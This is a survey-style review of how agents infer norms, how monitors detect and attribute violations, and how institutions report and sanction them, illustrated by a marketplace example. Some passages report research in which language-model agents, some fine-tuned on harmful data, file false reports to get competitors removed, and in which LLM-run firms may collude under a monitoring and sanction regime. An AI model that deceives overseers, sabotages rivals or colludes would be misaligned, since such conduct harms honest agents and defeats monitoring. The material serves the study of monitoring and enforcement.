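The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from those of others, and hardly at all from compliant behaviour. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Every violation in this game produces a red X, so a single such move without an X was enough to refute this hypothesis. The model saw 173 of them but dropped the hypothesis only after receiving an X itself. Training a small model on similar norms raised its success on new ones from 0% to 14%, but it did not learn more from other agents' behaviour.

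### What can defeat the inference

**Some norms always apply together.** If everyone who eats in the park also litters, every observation is like the first one in the example, and the probability stays at 0.5 however long the newcomer watches. The newcomer can stay out of trouble by avoiding both acts, but a report of the violation should name both norms as possible explanations. Cranefield and colleagues describe a case where the ambiguity is harmless: if only two roads lead to a destination, a ban on one has the same effect as a duty to take the other, unless someone builds a third road.

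**Many breaches go unsanctioned.** Suppose other agents sanction only 10% of breaches, but the newcomer assumes 60%. The next three agents who only litter have a 73% chance of all escaping sanction. If they do, the newcomer's probability for "no littering" falls from 0.97 to 0.68. A newcomer who knew the true rate would avoid this mistake but would learn slowly. If agents sanctioned breaches no more often than innocent acts, sanctions would provide no evidence. In one of Savarimuthu and colleagues' experiments, punishers sanctioned only 5% of eating, but other agents could still learn the norm because nobody sanctioned innocent acts.

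**Agents may sanction for private reasons.** Cranefield and colleagues allow for this by assuming a small, fixed chance of an unrelated punishment after any action. But private reasons are rarely random. If one agent hates litter and yells at everyone who drops some, a newcomer will see many sanctions for littering and may conclude that the whole community has a norm against it. Counting how many different agents sanction the act would be better. Cranefield and colleagues suggest also considering how much the newcomer trusts each of them.

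The boundary between individual and societal norms can be unclear even with full information. In Savarimuthu and colleagues' park scenario, the norm begins as the personal standard of four agents out of 100 and spreads as others learn about it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists how to distinguish individual norms from societal ones among its research questions.

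**Habits can look like norms.** *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that different social processes can produce similar behaviour. A learner can also mistake an accidental pattern for a norm. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulation, the learner inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. Nobody had such a norm, but the cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody moved under those conditions.

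Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models could tell norms from habits. A group of agents shared its reasoning only with those who followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message. Individual members also had habits of their own that nobody enforced. The models often copied these habits along with the norm. In one case, the norm required one symbol, but the model also listed a second symbol and two odd words as required.

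Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and adding quirks such as writing a sonnet before answering. The models kept copying, and both their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm fell sharply. A better test of whether a feature is a norm is whether the group would have rejected the message without it. A newcomer could find out by leaving out one feature at a time.

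### Whether an inferred norm should share an enacted norm's identifier

The identifier of an enacted norm refers to an adopted text. A newcomer has only a hypothesis, so it should use a different kind of label. Suppose a new seller without access to the rulebook sees the marketplace fine sellers after they ship abroad and infers H1, "never ship abroad". The sellers had actually broken N2, because nobody had verified the foreign addresses. If the newcomer labelled its guess N2, it would tell other sellers to stop exporting and cite a norm that doesn't require this.

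With separate labels, the newcomer can later record that H1 was a mistaken version of N2. The record for H1 should include the observations behind it, the other norms that could explain them, and their probabilities.

An inferred norm can also change because the newcomer has more evidence, even if the community's norm has stayed the same. For example, the newcomer might replace "no littering" with "no littering near the fountain". Calling this version 2 of the norm could suggest an amendment that never took place. The date the norm came into force is also uncertain. Akinkunmi and Babalola's validity test requires a date of enactment, but the newcomer knows only when it first saw a sanction.

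Many social norms have no enacted text for an identifier to link to. Like common law, they have no fixed wording, and different newcomers may give the same norm different labels. Agents using PNI avoid this problem by asking about the norm's content ("is littering banned?") instead of its label. If a community wants to keep records of violations, its members can agree on a wording and a shared identifier, which comes close to enacting the norm.

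A newcomer's list will also have gaps. In *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, Alrawagfeh (2015) argues that if an agent hasn't identified an act as prohibited, obligatory or permitted, it should treat the act's status as unknown instead of assuming the act is allowed. If the newcomer has never seen anyone feed the ducks, it should report "unknown" rather than "no violation" when someone does.

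How much evidence the newcomer needs depends on what it plans to do. Using a bin takes almost no effort, so even a 0.70 probability of "no littering" is enough reason to use one. Accusing another agent of littering requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake would harm that agent.

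## Attributing violations in open agent societies

The identifier N2 specifies which norm a seller is accused of breaking, but it doesn't show that the accusation is true. A marketplace needs evidence of what happened and who did it before it accuses the seller. Such evidence is hard to get in an open agent society, where different parties build the agents, agents may join or leave, and nobody can see how they work inside. Agents often act unobserved, and the witnesses may be competitors who gain from a false accusation. By the time anyone notices a violation, the offender may have left and come back under another name.

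### Reconstructing acts that nobody saw

Observing every action is usually too expensive. Traffic authorities, for example, install speed radars only at selected spots. Some actions also happen where an institution has no access but have effects inside it. Authorities can't observe black-market deals, for instance, but they can detect the money laundering that follows. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) presents a monitor that infers agents' unobserved actions from information about the state of the world.

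In their example, three robots move between six offices, *a* to *f*. A norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies, and every robot has to move in each step. Robot r1 starts in *a*, r2 in *d* and r3 in *e*, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, the cameras record only r1, moving from *a* to *b*. In the second step, they record r3 moving from *a* to *b*. The monitor can then reason as follows:

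- r3 was in *a* when the second step began, so it must have moved there from *e* in the first step. Since r1 was in *a* when the first step began, r3 broke the norm.
- From *d*, r2 could only go to *a* or *e*. Robots occupied both offices when the first step began, so r2 broke the norm wherever it went.

Criado and Such call r3's violation "identified" because the monitor can determine which forbidden act r3 performed, and r2's "discovered" because it can determine only that r2 performed one. They write that a monitor that used only recorded actions would detect no violation here. That is true of the first step, but the norm as written also forbids r3's recorded move into *b*, because r1 was still there when the second step began.

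A report of a discovered violation can contain a false detail. In the example, r2 actually moved to *a*, but the algorithm selects the move to *e* to represent the violation. With several norms, the reported identifier can also be wrong. If an agent had only two possible acts, one breaking N1 and the other N2, the monitor can infer that the agent broke a norm but not which one. Criado and Such suggest assuming that it broke the less important norm, in line with the presumption of innocence. This may be a fair basis for a penalty, but the report should list both norms, as with the minimal diagnoses for order 23.

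Being certain of a violation also doesn't settle who is to blame. The monitor can establish r2's violation with certainty because r2 had no lawful move. Criado and Such say their method isn't meant to determine responsibility. An agent with only forbidden options may be subject to a badly designed norm, or it may have put itself in that position, like a driver who starts to overtake and then has to speed.

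The monitor can search for unseen acts in two ways. *Full reconstruction* lists every combination of acts that fits the known facts and keeps only the acts that appear in all of them. If 20 unseen robots have three possible moves each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. *Approximate reconstruction* considers each robot separately, so it checks only 60 moves in this example, but it can miss conclusions that depend on the combined acts of several agents.

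A monitor can show that an agent violated a prohibition by finding the forbidden act, and that the agent fulfilled an obligation by finding the required act. To conclude that an agent missed an obligation, the monitor must know what every agent did in that step. Otherwise it returns "unknown", which avoids the false reports that negation as failure can produce. Knowing every agent's acts is more than a duty like N1 requires, because other sellers' acts are irrelevant to whether this seller shipped. Obligations in this model also have no deadlines, so a designer would have to extend it to cover N1's 48 hours.

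In the marketplace, order 25 has a payment at hour 0 and no shipping record. A stock check finds the parcel on the shelf at hour 40, and the buyer receives it at hour 70. The parcel left between those times, so the monitor can't yet tell whether the seller met the hour-48 deadline. If every courier delivers within 20 hours, the parcel left at hour 50 or later, and the seller broke N1. But if the seller used a slower courier that the monitor doesn't know about, the parcel could have left at hour 45. Criado and Such's method likewise needs a complete list of what agents can do, which the operator of an open system may not have.

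They tested the method in simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The simple monitor in this comparison uses only the moves that cameras record, and the other monitor adds approximate reconstruction:

| Corridors with cameras | Simple monitor | Reconstruction: identified | Reconstruction: discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
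| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

The benefit of reconstruction depends heavily on how many options the agents have. When there were only as many corridors as offices, reconstruction identified 98% of violations and the simple monitor detected 51%. When corridors linked every pair of offices, reconstruction identified 49% and discovered another 7%, while the simple monitor detected 42%. Agents in an open marketplace usually have many options, so the smaller improvement is more realistic.

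The approximate method matched full reconstruction in small buildings with a single norm. Other simulations used small, randomly generated scenarios with several norms, and monitors saw 40% of actions. In these, full reconstruction detected 56% of violations, the approximate method 45% and the simple monitor 32%. None of the simulations gave the monitor a wrong or incomplete list of possible actions, so they don't show how often it would accuse an innocent agent in practice.

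### Paying agents to watch one another

Someone has to pay for monitoring. Fines are an unreliable source of funding because an offender may leave without paying and rejoin under a different name. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) propose relying on fees for using the system instead. The journal version is *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018).

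Their example is a website where agents post content and a norm forbids, say, abusive comments. The site uses tokens, which have no value except for posting:

1. An agent that wants to post pays one token to a randomly chosen agent.
2. Agents with fewer than *k* tokens volunteer to check the post, and the system picks one at random.
3. If the volunteer finds a violation, the site discards the post, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the volunteer 1/*b* tokens, where *b* is the share of posts that violate the norm.

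If 20% of posts are bad, the reward for finding one is five tokens, so a volunteer earns one token per check on average. The payments go through random agents to keep the number of tokens constant. Agents wouldn't need to work if there were too many tokens, and often couldn't afford to post if there were too few. A volunteer that only pretends to check earns nothing. False alarms earn nothing either, because the volunteer has to provide evidence that others can verify with almost no effort.

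When violations are accidental, volunteers can check every post and catch every bad one. Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough agents who care enough about future posts, there is a threshold *k* at which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating from the rule. However, an outcome where nobody volunteers is also stable, so the operator has to announce the rule and ask agents to follow it.

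When agents break the norm deliberately, perfect enforcement is impossible. If volunteers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one. Volunteers would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking, and agents could post bad content again.

The operator can still make bad posts as rare as it likes. Suppose a bad post is worth κ times as much to its author as a good one. The system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ and decides whether to check only after the agent has submitted it. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ, so its expected value is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as for a good post. Agents have no reason to prefer either kind, and the operator can steer them towards a target share of bad posts, β\*. It does this by changing the probability of a check whenever the observed share β drifts away from the target:

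```
probability of a check = 1 − β* / (β × κ)
```

If a bad post is worth twice as much as a good one and the target share of bad posts is 1%, the system normally checks half of all posts. If the share rises to 2%, it checks 75%, and agents no longer gain from bad posts. At the target, half of the bad posts go unchecked, so about 0.5% of all posts are violations that reach the website. The operator can't aim for zero, because volunteers check posts only for the chance of finding a violation.

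The theorems assume a "sufficiently large" system, so Alechina and colleagues used simulations to see how large it must be. Agents had two tokens each on average, volunteered if they had fewer than five, and posted bad content 20% of the time. With 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the predicted one for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times greater, which they think may still be tolerable. Even when the tokens were distributed extremely unequally at the start, the system approached the predicted distribution within about five rounds per agent.

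These results show that the tokens keep circulating. The simulated agents follow the volunteering rule by assumption, so the simulations don't show whether real agents would do the checking.

The scheme gives newcomers no tokens. Otherwise, an agent could spend its starting tokens, leave, and return under a new name for more, without ever checking a post. However, the operator still can't tell when two names belong to the same owner. If seller S17 breaks N1 three times, leaves, and comes back as S94, the marketplace will treat S94's next late parcel as a first offence, even though all three earlier reports have the right norm, order and hour. The scheme also uses digital signatures, but these link a post to a name, not to the owner behind it. Owners who run many names at once are also a problem, because each name can receive other agents' tokens without doing any work.

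The scheme covers only prohibitions of single acts or their results. It suits N2, because another agent can check the address before the parcel leaves, but not N1, because a seller that fails to ship submits nothing to check.

Offering the same reward for every violation would also encourage volunteers to look only for the most common one. If sellers break one norm on 20% of orders and another on 1%, a five-token reward covers the cost of checking for the common violation but almost never covers the cost of checking for the rare one. The marketplace could set a separate fee and reward for each norm if volunteers include the norm's identifier in their claims.

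### Witnesses who gain from lying

Evidence is often impractical to verify in full, which lets agents use false reports against competitors. Ye and Steinhardt studied this in simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half of the language model agents were meant to follow the norms. The other half were bad agents, some fine-tuned on unrelated harmful data, such as insecure code, and others prompted to win at all costs. At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported.

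The fine-tuned agents abused reports without being trained to do so. One explained a report by saying that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the platform removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The fine-tuned agents' reports in the fishery were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others reduced the reporting agents' catch.

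Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make reporting more reliable. The simplest was to have a small language model check every report. This helped in all 12 combinations of environment and type of bad agent, but a liar whose report failed could file another. The next version also removed any agent whose report failed the check. It worked well against agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports, but it removed agents for honest mistakes as well as for lies. With fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than removing agents at random.

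The other two mechanisms keep a reliability score for each witness. For an agent with *v* accurate and *f* false reports, the version with escalating penalties uses:

```
reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + ... + f))
```

A new agent starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the scores of everyone who has reported a target and checks the target only when the total reaches 2/3. The version without escalation replaces the last term in the formula with *f*. The formulas give these results for an agent with no accurate reports:

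| False reports | Score without escalation | Score with escalation | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3 (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 / 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 / 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 / 36 |

Escalation makes it much harder to hide lies among honest reports. Over 300 reports, an agent that never lets its score fall below 2/3 can file 100 false reports without escalation but only nine with it.

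At the same rate of removing violators, Ye and Steinhardt's best mechanism wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the original rule. They also compared the two rates in an overall score, where random removal gets 1. With fine-tuned agents, escalating penalties raised this score from 1.33 to 2.76 in marketing, from 1.10 to 2.39 for chatbots, and from 3.14 to 4.47 in the fishery. No mechanism was always best, but escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations.

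However, reliability scores don't work well if agents can change their names. A witness with a score of 0.10 could leave and return under a new name with the starting score of 0.67. The simulations don't test this because no new agents join them. A lower starting score would reduce the benefit of returning, but the platform would then ignore an honest newcomer's report unless others supported it. A witness with fewer than six accurate reports has a similar problem after one false report, because its score drops below 2/3 and its next report can't trigger a check by itself.

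The error rates also depend on who decides which agents really broke a norm. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini for this and compared its verdicts with those of a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents:

| Simulation | Agreement | Missed by GPT-5 mini, among agents the stronger judge flagged | Flagged by GPT-5 mini, among agents the stronger judge cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
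| marketing | 88.8% | 24% | 3% |
| chatbots | 80.8% | 20% | 18% |
| fishery | 81.5% | 24% | 6% |

Agreement here means only that both judges thought an agent had broken some norm, or both thought it had broken none. Since GPT-5 mini doesn't have to name the broken norm, the judges could agree about an agent while having different norms in mind. Their agreement on which norm an agent broke can't be higher than these figures and may be much lower.

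The small model that checks reports has the same limitation. It receives the witness's reason but is instructed to check whether the target broke any norm. A seller that falsely accuses a competitor of breaking N2 could gain reliability if the competitor had broken another norm by shipping a parcel late. To prevent this, witnesses should have to state which norm they think the target broke, and the model should check that norm.

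### Two agents who could each have shipped the order

Even with complete and honest evidence, it can be unclear whom to hold to account when several agents share a duty. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, distinguish three groups for each norm:

- the *addressees*, to whom the norm applies;
- the *actors*, who must perform or avoid the act;
- the *responsibles*, who must see that the norm is upheld and who can face sanctions if it is not.

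When the law requires children under 16 to attend school, the children are the addressees and actors, but their parents are responsible. When a removal company hires a specialist to move a piano, the company is the addressee and is responsible, while the specialist is the actor.

A norm may require every actor to do its part, or only one of them to act. For example, each conference reviewer must return their own reviews, but only one member of a project team has to file the meeting report. If nobody files it, the whole team has failed to comply, even though no particular member had to file it.

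Order 26 raises the same problem. The buyer pays at hour 0. The seller's two warehouse agents, East and West, both have the item in stock, but neither has shipped it by hour 48. The norm is N1, the instance is order 26, and the violation occurs at hour 48, but the agent to blame depends on what the seller and the warehouses have agreed. In the table, W1 is the seller's internal norm, which requires a warehouse that receives an order to ship it in time for the seller to comply with N1.

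| Arrangement | Who must act | Who is responsible | Who faces a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either warehouse may ship, and the seller answers for both | East or West | seller | seller |
| The seller gave the order to East at hour 5 | East | seller for N1, East for W1 | seller, and East if the seller enforces W1 |
| The warehouses answer jointly | East or West | East and West | both warehouses |

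If either warehouse may ship, neither has broken a duty of its own, because each could leave the order to the other. If the seller gave the order to East, the seller has breached N1 and East has separately breached W1. With separate identifiers, the buyer can claim the refund from the seller without getting involved in the seller's dispute with East.

Aldewereld and colleagues treat the responsible agents as the ones who can face a sanction, but it is useful to record separately who is responsible and who can be sanctioned. For example, a warehouse manager may be responsible for getting parcels out on time, while the refund comes from the seller's account. Their notation for a violation, *viol*(*G*, *A*, *R*, φ), contains the addressees, actors, responsibles and required outcome. Adding the norm's identifier would make it possible to distinguish a breach of N1 from a breach of the premium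 contract P1.

They also require the responsible agents to have power over the actors. In their cloud computing example, a computing officer and a domain expert share responsibility for an experiment. The officer has no authority over the agents that provide the data and algorithms, so it can't take charge of the experiment. Similarly, the seller could reasonably be responsible for East's delays only if it could give East orders.

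The responsible agents may also divide a duty between them. For example, East could agree to pack the parcel and West to hand it to the courier. A monitor can tell which of them failed only if it has a record of this agreement. Aldewereld and colleagues do not specify how the agents reach such an agreement. Each part of the duty should have an identifier that refers to N1.

A prohibition creates a different problem, because somebody did act. Suppose a parcel for order 27 goes to an unverified address. The seller has broken N2, but only one of the warehouses sent the parcel, and the log doesn't show which. If a stock count shows that West still has all its items, East must have sent it. Criado and Such's monitor uses this kind of reasoning. Without a stock count, the report should say that either East or West sent the parcel. Even if East sends 80% of the seller's parcels, always blaming East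 would be wrong in about one such case in five.

Joint responsibility avoids the need to find the sender. One of Aldewereld and colleagues' examples is a class that will miss its morning break unless the child who broke a flowerpot confesses. This pressures the culprit but also punishes innocent children. Joint responsibility is easier to defend if the warehouses accepted it in advance.

A designer can also use group norms to specify who violates a limit on the number of people in an elevator. The violation comes from the combined effect of nine people's acts, since entering is not itself forbidden. The designer can hold everyone in the elevator responsible or only the last person to enter. The norm's identifier can be used to determine who is responsible only if the norm includes this choice.

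### Two institutions and one parcel

Everything so far assumes that the marketplace's rules apply. But according to *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018), agents belong to a single normative system only in an ideal case. Drivers, for example, follow both traffic law and informal etiquette. A single system usually has meta-rules that determine when each norm applies and which has priority, but two separate systems may have no meta-rules in common.

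Suppose the marketplace sells order 28, but the buyer pays through an independent payment service that has its own norm, also called N1, which forbids sellers from shipping before a fraud check ends at hour 72. A report that the seller "broke N1" is now ambiguous. Adding a prefix for the institution removes the ambiguity, so the marketplace's norm becomes M:N1 and the payment service's becomes P:N1.

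The seller still can't comply with both norms. If the buyer pays at hour 0, M:N1 requires shipment by hour 48, and P:N1 forbids it until hour 72. Shipping at hour 40 breaks only P:N1, shipping at hour 72 breaks only M:N1, and shipping at hour 60 breaks both.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) distinguishes three ways in which norms can conflict when they apply in the same circumstances:

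- **Direct:** the norms concern the same act, as M:N1 and P:N1 do during the first 48 hours.
- **Indirect:** one act includes the other. For example, the marketplace might require express shipping while the payment service forbids any shipping.
- **Intersecting:** the acts overlap only in part. If the marketplace permits shipping abroad and the payment service forbids shipping batteries, the norms conflict only over batteries going abroad.

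A program can look for such conflicts by comparing the two rulebooks, but the comparison doesn't show which institution has authority over the order. The marketplace could rank M:N1 above P:N1, as it might rank two of its own norms, but the payment service has no reason to accept that ranking.

Whether an institution's norm binds an agent depends on where the institution's authority comes from. *Governing Governance* (2017) explains that institutions can arise from legislation, contracts or social acceptance. In legal positivism, the validity of a legal rule depends on its source. If the payment service's authority rests on a contract that the seller never accepted, P:N1 doesn't bind the seller, and evidence about the shipment can't establish a breach of it. The monitor should therefore record which version of each set of terms the seller accepted, and when.

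If the seller accepted both contracts and neither specifies which prevails, both norms apply. For a parcel that left at hour 60, the monitor should issue two findings, one for M:N1 and one for P:N1, and note the conflict in each. Only someone with authority over both institutions, such as a court or an arbitrator they have agreed on, can decide whether to set one finding aside.

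## Reporting a violation and deciding the response

People and programs that took no part in finding a violation still have to act on it. The seller needs to know what to correct, the buyer may have to prove that a refund is due, and an arbitrator may have to check both claims months later. The monitor should therefore put everything they need into one record.

### What a violation report should contain

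Suppose the marketplace reports the breach on order 17 at hour 72. A usable report would look like this:

| Field | Entry for order 17 |
|---|---|
| Report number | R1; replaces no earlier report |
| Agent | the seller |
| Norm and version | M:N1, version 1 (ship within 48 hours of acknowledged payment) |
| Instance | the seller's duty to ship order 17 |
| Situation | acknowledgement of payment for order 17 at hour 0 |
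| Time of breach | hour 48 |
| Time of finding | hour 72 |
| Evidence | payment record at hour 0; no shipping record before hour 60 |
| Method | database query for N1 |
| Confidence | high, provided that the shipping log is complete |
| Rival norms | none |
| Repair | no refund by hour 72; see report R2 on N3 |

A single confidence figure for the whole report wouldn't show whether the doubt is about the norm or the agent. For order 27, the marketplace is certain that someone broke N2 but doesn't know which warehouse sent the parcel. For order 23, it knows the seller but not the norm, so the report should list both N1 and N2 as candidates. The meaning of "confidence" also depends on the method. A query is as reliable as the log it searches, whereas for a language model judge, the relevant figure is its precision on that norm.

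The repair field is there because some norms depend on it. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) points out that fully specifying a norm requires knowing whether a violation has already led to a repair or punishment. Without that information, the marketplace can't determine when a duty to repair or punish begins and ends.

Online platforms in the European Union already have to send users something similar. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons whenever a hosting service removes a user's content or restricts access to it. The statement must include the type of restriction, the grounds and the facts, so that the user can understand the decision and perhaps challenge it. The data format in the Commission's *API and Schema* also has fields for a link to the ground, the source of the complaint, and whether detection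 and decision were automated. The source matters in the marketplace too, because competitors may file false reports. A link to a long page of terms would be a poor substitute for a norm identifier, because the user would still have to guess which clause applied.

### Notification, repair and sanction

Akinkunmi and Babalola's 2021 enforcement procedure gives offenders a chance to repair the damage before they face a sanction. An enforcing agent, here the marketplace, detects the violation and decides whether the offender is liable for it. Three norms then govern the response:

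- The *violation-notification norm* obliges the marketplace to tell the seller, within a set time, what repair it owes and by when.
- The *notification response norm* obliges the seller to make the repair within a set time of receiving the message.
- The *notification response enforcement norm* obliges the marketplace to sanction the seller if it doesn't.

On order 17, the seller misses the shipping deadline at hour 48 and the refund deadline in N3 at hour 72, which makes it liable. If the marketplace notifies the seller at hour 74 and allows 24 hours for the refund, the seller can avoid a sanction by paying before hour 98.

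The enforcement norms have the same five-part form as N1, so each has an identifier, and a monitor can report the marketplace for breaking one. Such reports matter because the seller's duty to respond begins only when the message arrives. If the marketplace never sends it, the seller can't be sanctioned under this procedure. Akinkunmi and Babalola leave open the possibility of regimenting the enforcing agent, which here could mean having the software send the message automatically.

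A seller that pays every refund on request can ship late as often as it likes without a sanction. This may be acceptable if the refund covers the buyer's loss. It works less well for N2, because a seller often can't recover a parcel it sent to the wrong person.

The 2021 paper defines liability in two ways. In the introduction, an offender is liable only if it has "failed to conform to all contrary to duty norms". In the formal part, it is liable if it has violated at least one of them, or if none exists. The first wording is ambiguous, but if it means that the offender failed every such norm, the definitions conflict. To see this, add a second repair norm:

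- **N5:** after a breach of N1, send the buyer a new delivery date within 12 hours of the missed deadline.

| Refund under N3 | New date under N5 | Liable if it failed all repair norms | Liable if it failed at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid | sent | no | no |
| paid | not sent | no | yes |
| not paid | sent | no | yes |
| not paid | not sent | yes | yes |

Under the first definition, the seller could keep the delivery fee and escape liability by sending a free message. If the seller neither refunds the fee nor sends the message, it becomes liable at hour 60 under the second definition, when the new date is overdue, but only at hour 72 under the first.

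The first definition suits repairs that are alternatives, such as a refund or a replacement. But the second definition also gives the right result for alternatives if the designer writes them as one norm with "or" in it. The marketplace should therefore use the second definition and give N3 and N5 separate identifiers, so that the notification can specify which repair is missing.

The Open Digital Rights Language can express such links. In W3C's *Formal Semantics*, a prohibition may include a *remedy* for its violation, and an obligation may include a *consequence* of not fulfilling it. N3 and N5 would both be consequences of N1.

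### The same norm broken for different reasons

Liability in this procedure depends on what the seller does after the violation, but the reason for the violation may also matter. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call intentional violations "disobedience" and distinguish four types. Three of their examples involve a driverless car that breaks the speed limit:

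- **Direct disobedience:** a taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner.
- **Justified exception:** a taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency.
- **Trolling:** a car always speeds because its owner wants everyone to know that the fines don't matter to someone so rich.

The fourth type is **civil disobedience**. In the example, activists openly post images of female nipples on a platform that prohibits them. They accept the bans because they want the platform to change its rule, which also affects images about breastfeeding and breast cancer.

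The norm identifier would be the same for all three cars, so the institution needs other information to choose a response. Slavkovik and colleagues' classifier works roughly as follows:

| Type | What the institution needs besides the norm identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| unintentional violation | an acceptable excuse | usually a milder response, and better information for agents |
| justified exception | an acceptable justification, and a policy that allows a waiver | waive or reduce the sanction |
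| civil disobedience | a public declaration, an acceptable explanation, a call for reform and willingness to accept the sanction | sanction, and record the protest for a review of the norm |
| trolling | a public declaration, confirmation that the agent offers no reason, signs such as boasting, and evidence that it wants the sanction | sanction, and exclude the case from the review |
| direct disobedience | nothing further | sanction, and check whether monitoring needs to improve |

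The institution keeps its norms separate from its enforcement policy, so it records a justified exception as a violation with a waiver. By contrast, the compliance program of Robaldo and colleagues drops a violation from its record once the offender has compensated for it. If new evidence changes the violation's type, the institution records the change and keeps the old classification.

Direct disobedience is supposed to contain intentional violations, but it is also the category for everything that doesn't fit elsewhere. A seller that breaks N2 because of a software fault but can't explain why would end up there. Such cases may be common in an open system. "Unexplained" would be a more accurate label for the category.

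Agents could benefit from offering false excuses. Slavkovik and colleagues require an argument to be, at a minimum, relevant, consistent with the agent's account and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If no record shows whether the seller's address checker was working, the seller could still falsely claim that it had failed and receive the milder response. The marketplace should therefore require positive evidence for excuses that the seller could easily have documented.

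The procedure also assigns one type to each event, even though the paper says that each violated norm instance should have its own. Suppose a seller violates two norms by sending an uninsured parcel to an unverified address, then shows that a clinic urgently needed the contents. This might justify skipping the address check, but not leaving the parcel uninsured. With one type for the whole event, the marketplace has to treat both violations as exceptions or neither. It could avoid this by classifying each norm identifier separately.

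The paper is conceptual and tests no system. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy implementation in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the design's weaknesses than analysis did. They also assume a single normative system and an institution that makes no mistakes, and they leave the process for contesting its decisions to future work. A marketplace can't wait for that process, because some of its reports will be wrong. At the least, it should let the seller add to the report what happened and why before the marketplace decides on a sanction.

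### Excuses and justifications

Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish an excuse, which explains why obeying was outside the agent's control, from a justification, which gives a reason not to sanction it. They draw on two earlier lists of excuses. The philosopher Bernard Gert recognises limited knowledge, duress, lack of time and institutional pressure. Boella, van der Torre and Villata (2009), in *Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks*, distinguish five classes, each of which could apply to a late parcel:

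| Class of excuse | What the seller might say | What the marketplace could check |
|---|---|---|
| epistemic (knowledge) | "I never received the payment notice." | delivery record of the notice |
| power-based (ability) | "The couriers were on strike." | whether other couriers were available |
| norm-based (conflicting norms) | "The payment service told me to wait." | the identifier and version of the other norm |
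| counts-as (interpretation) | "I thought handing it to my warehouse counted as shipping." | the definition of shipping that N1 uses |
| social (others' behaviour) | "Every seller ships late in December." | other sellers' records |

Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure doesn't distinguish between these classes, but the marketplace should, because each needs a different correction. An epistemic excuse may mean that notices aren't arriving, while a counts-as excuse may mean that the definition of shipping is unclear. The term "unintentional violation" also doesn't describe every class accurately. A seller that obeys the payment service instead of the marketplace has broken N1 on purpose, even if it couldn't obey both.

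*Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (Singh and Singh, 2023) lists four possible grounds for justifying a violation: the interests of the people an agent represents, their values, the public interest, and protest against a norm. It also adapts three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, the questions are whether a collision was imminent, whether the car believed it was, and whether risking several head-on collisions was a sensible way to avoid a minor one.

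The clinic's parcel might pass the first two tests but fail the third if a phone call could have verified the address in five minutes. The second test is the hardest to apply in an open system because it concerns the agent's beliefs. A message from the clinic that reached the seller before shipping would be better evidence than an explanation the seller wrote after receiving the violation report.

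Singh and Singh base their analysis on court cases instead of invented examples. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), a man tied his boat to a private dock during a storm, and the owner's employee untied it. The boat was destroyed and the man's family was injured. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock, so it was not trespass. Under Slavkovik and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, a waived violation stays on record. To get the court's result, the marketplace should write the exception into the norm.

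### Rules, logs and sanctions in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a system that connects rule identifiers to sanctions. In each round of their simulation, two firms run by language models decide how much of each of two products to make, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms can keep prices high by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product.

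The institution publishes its rules in a machine-readable file called a manifest. Each rule has an identifier, such as "P2_independent_decision", which obliges firms to choose quantities independently. The identifier links the rule to permitted changes in a firm's status, such as from "active" to "warning". Enforcement then works in four steps:

1. A program called the Oracle checks public market data against fixed thresholds. If it finds signs of collusion, it opens a case with the rule's identifier and the evidence.
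2. A published decision procedure uses the case and the firm's current status to select a change of status.
3. A program called the Controller checks that the manifest allows this change, then applies the sanction.
4. The Controller adds the case, the change and the sanction to a log that nobody can edit, along with a digital fingerprint of the manifest.

Any change to the rules produces a different fingerprint, so the fingerprint works like a version number. A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), describes interfaces for looking up each agent's status, number of violations and past sanctions.

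Sanctions start with a warning and rise to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The final sanction is a temporary suspension from the market. A firm that improves for two consecutive rounds earns a credit, which it can use to reduce its fine by one level.

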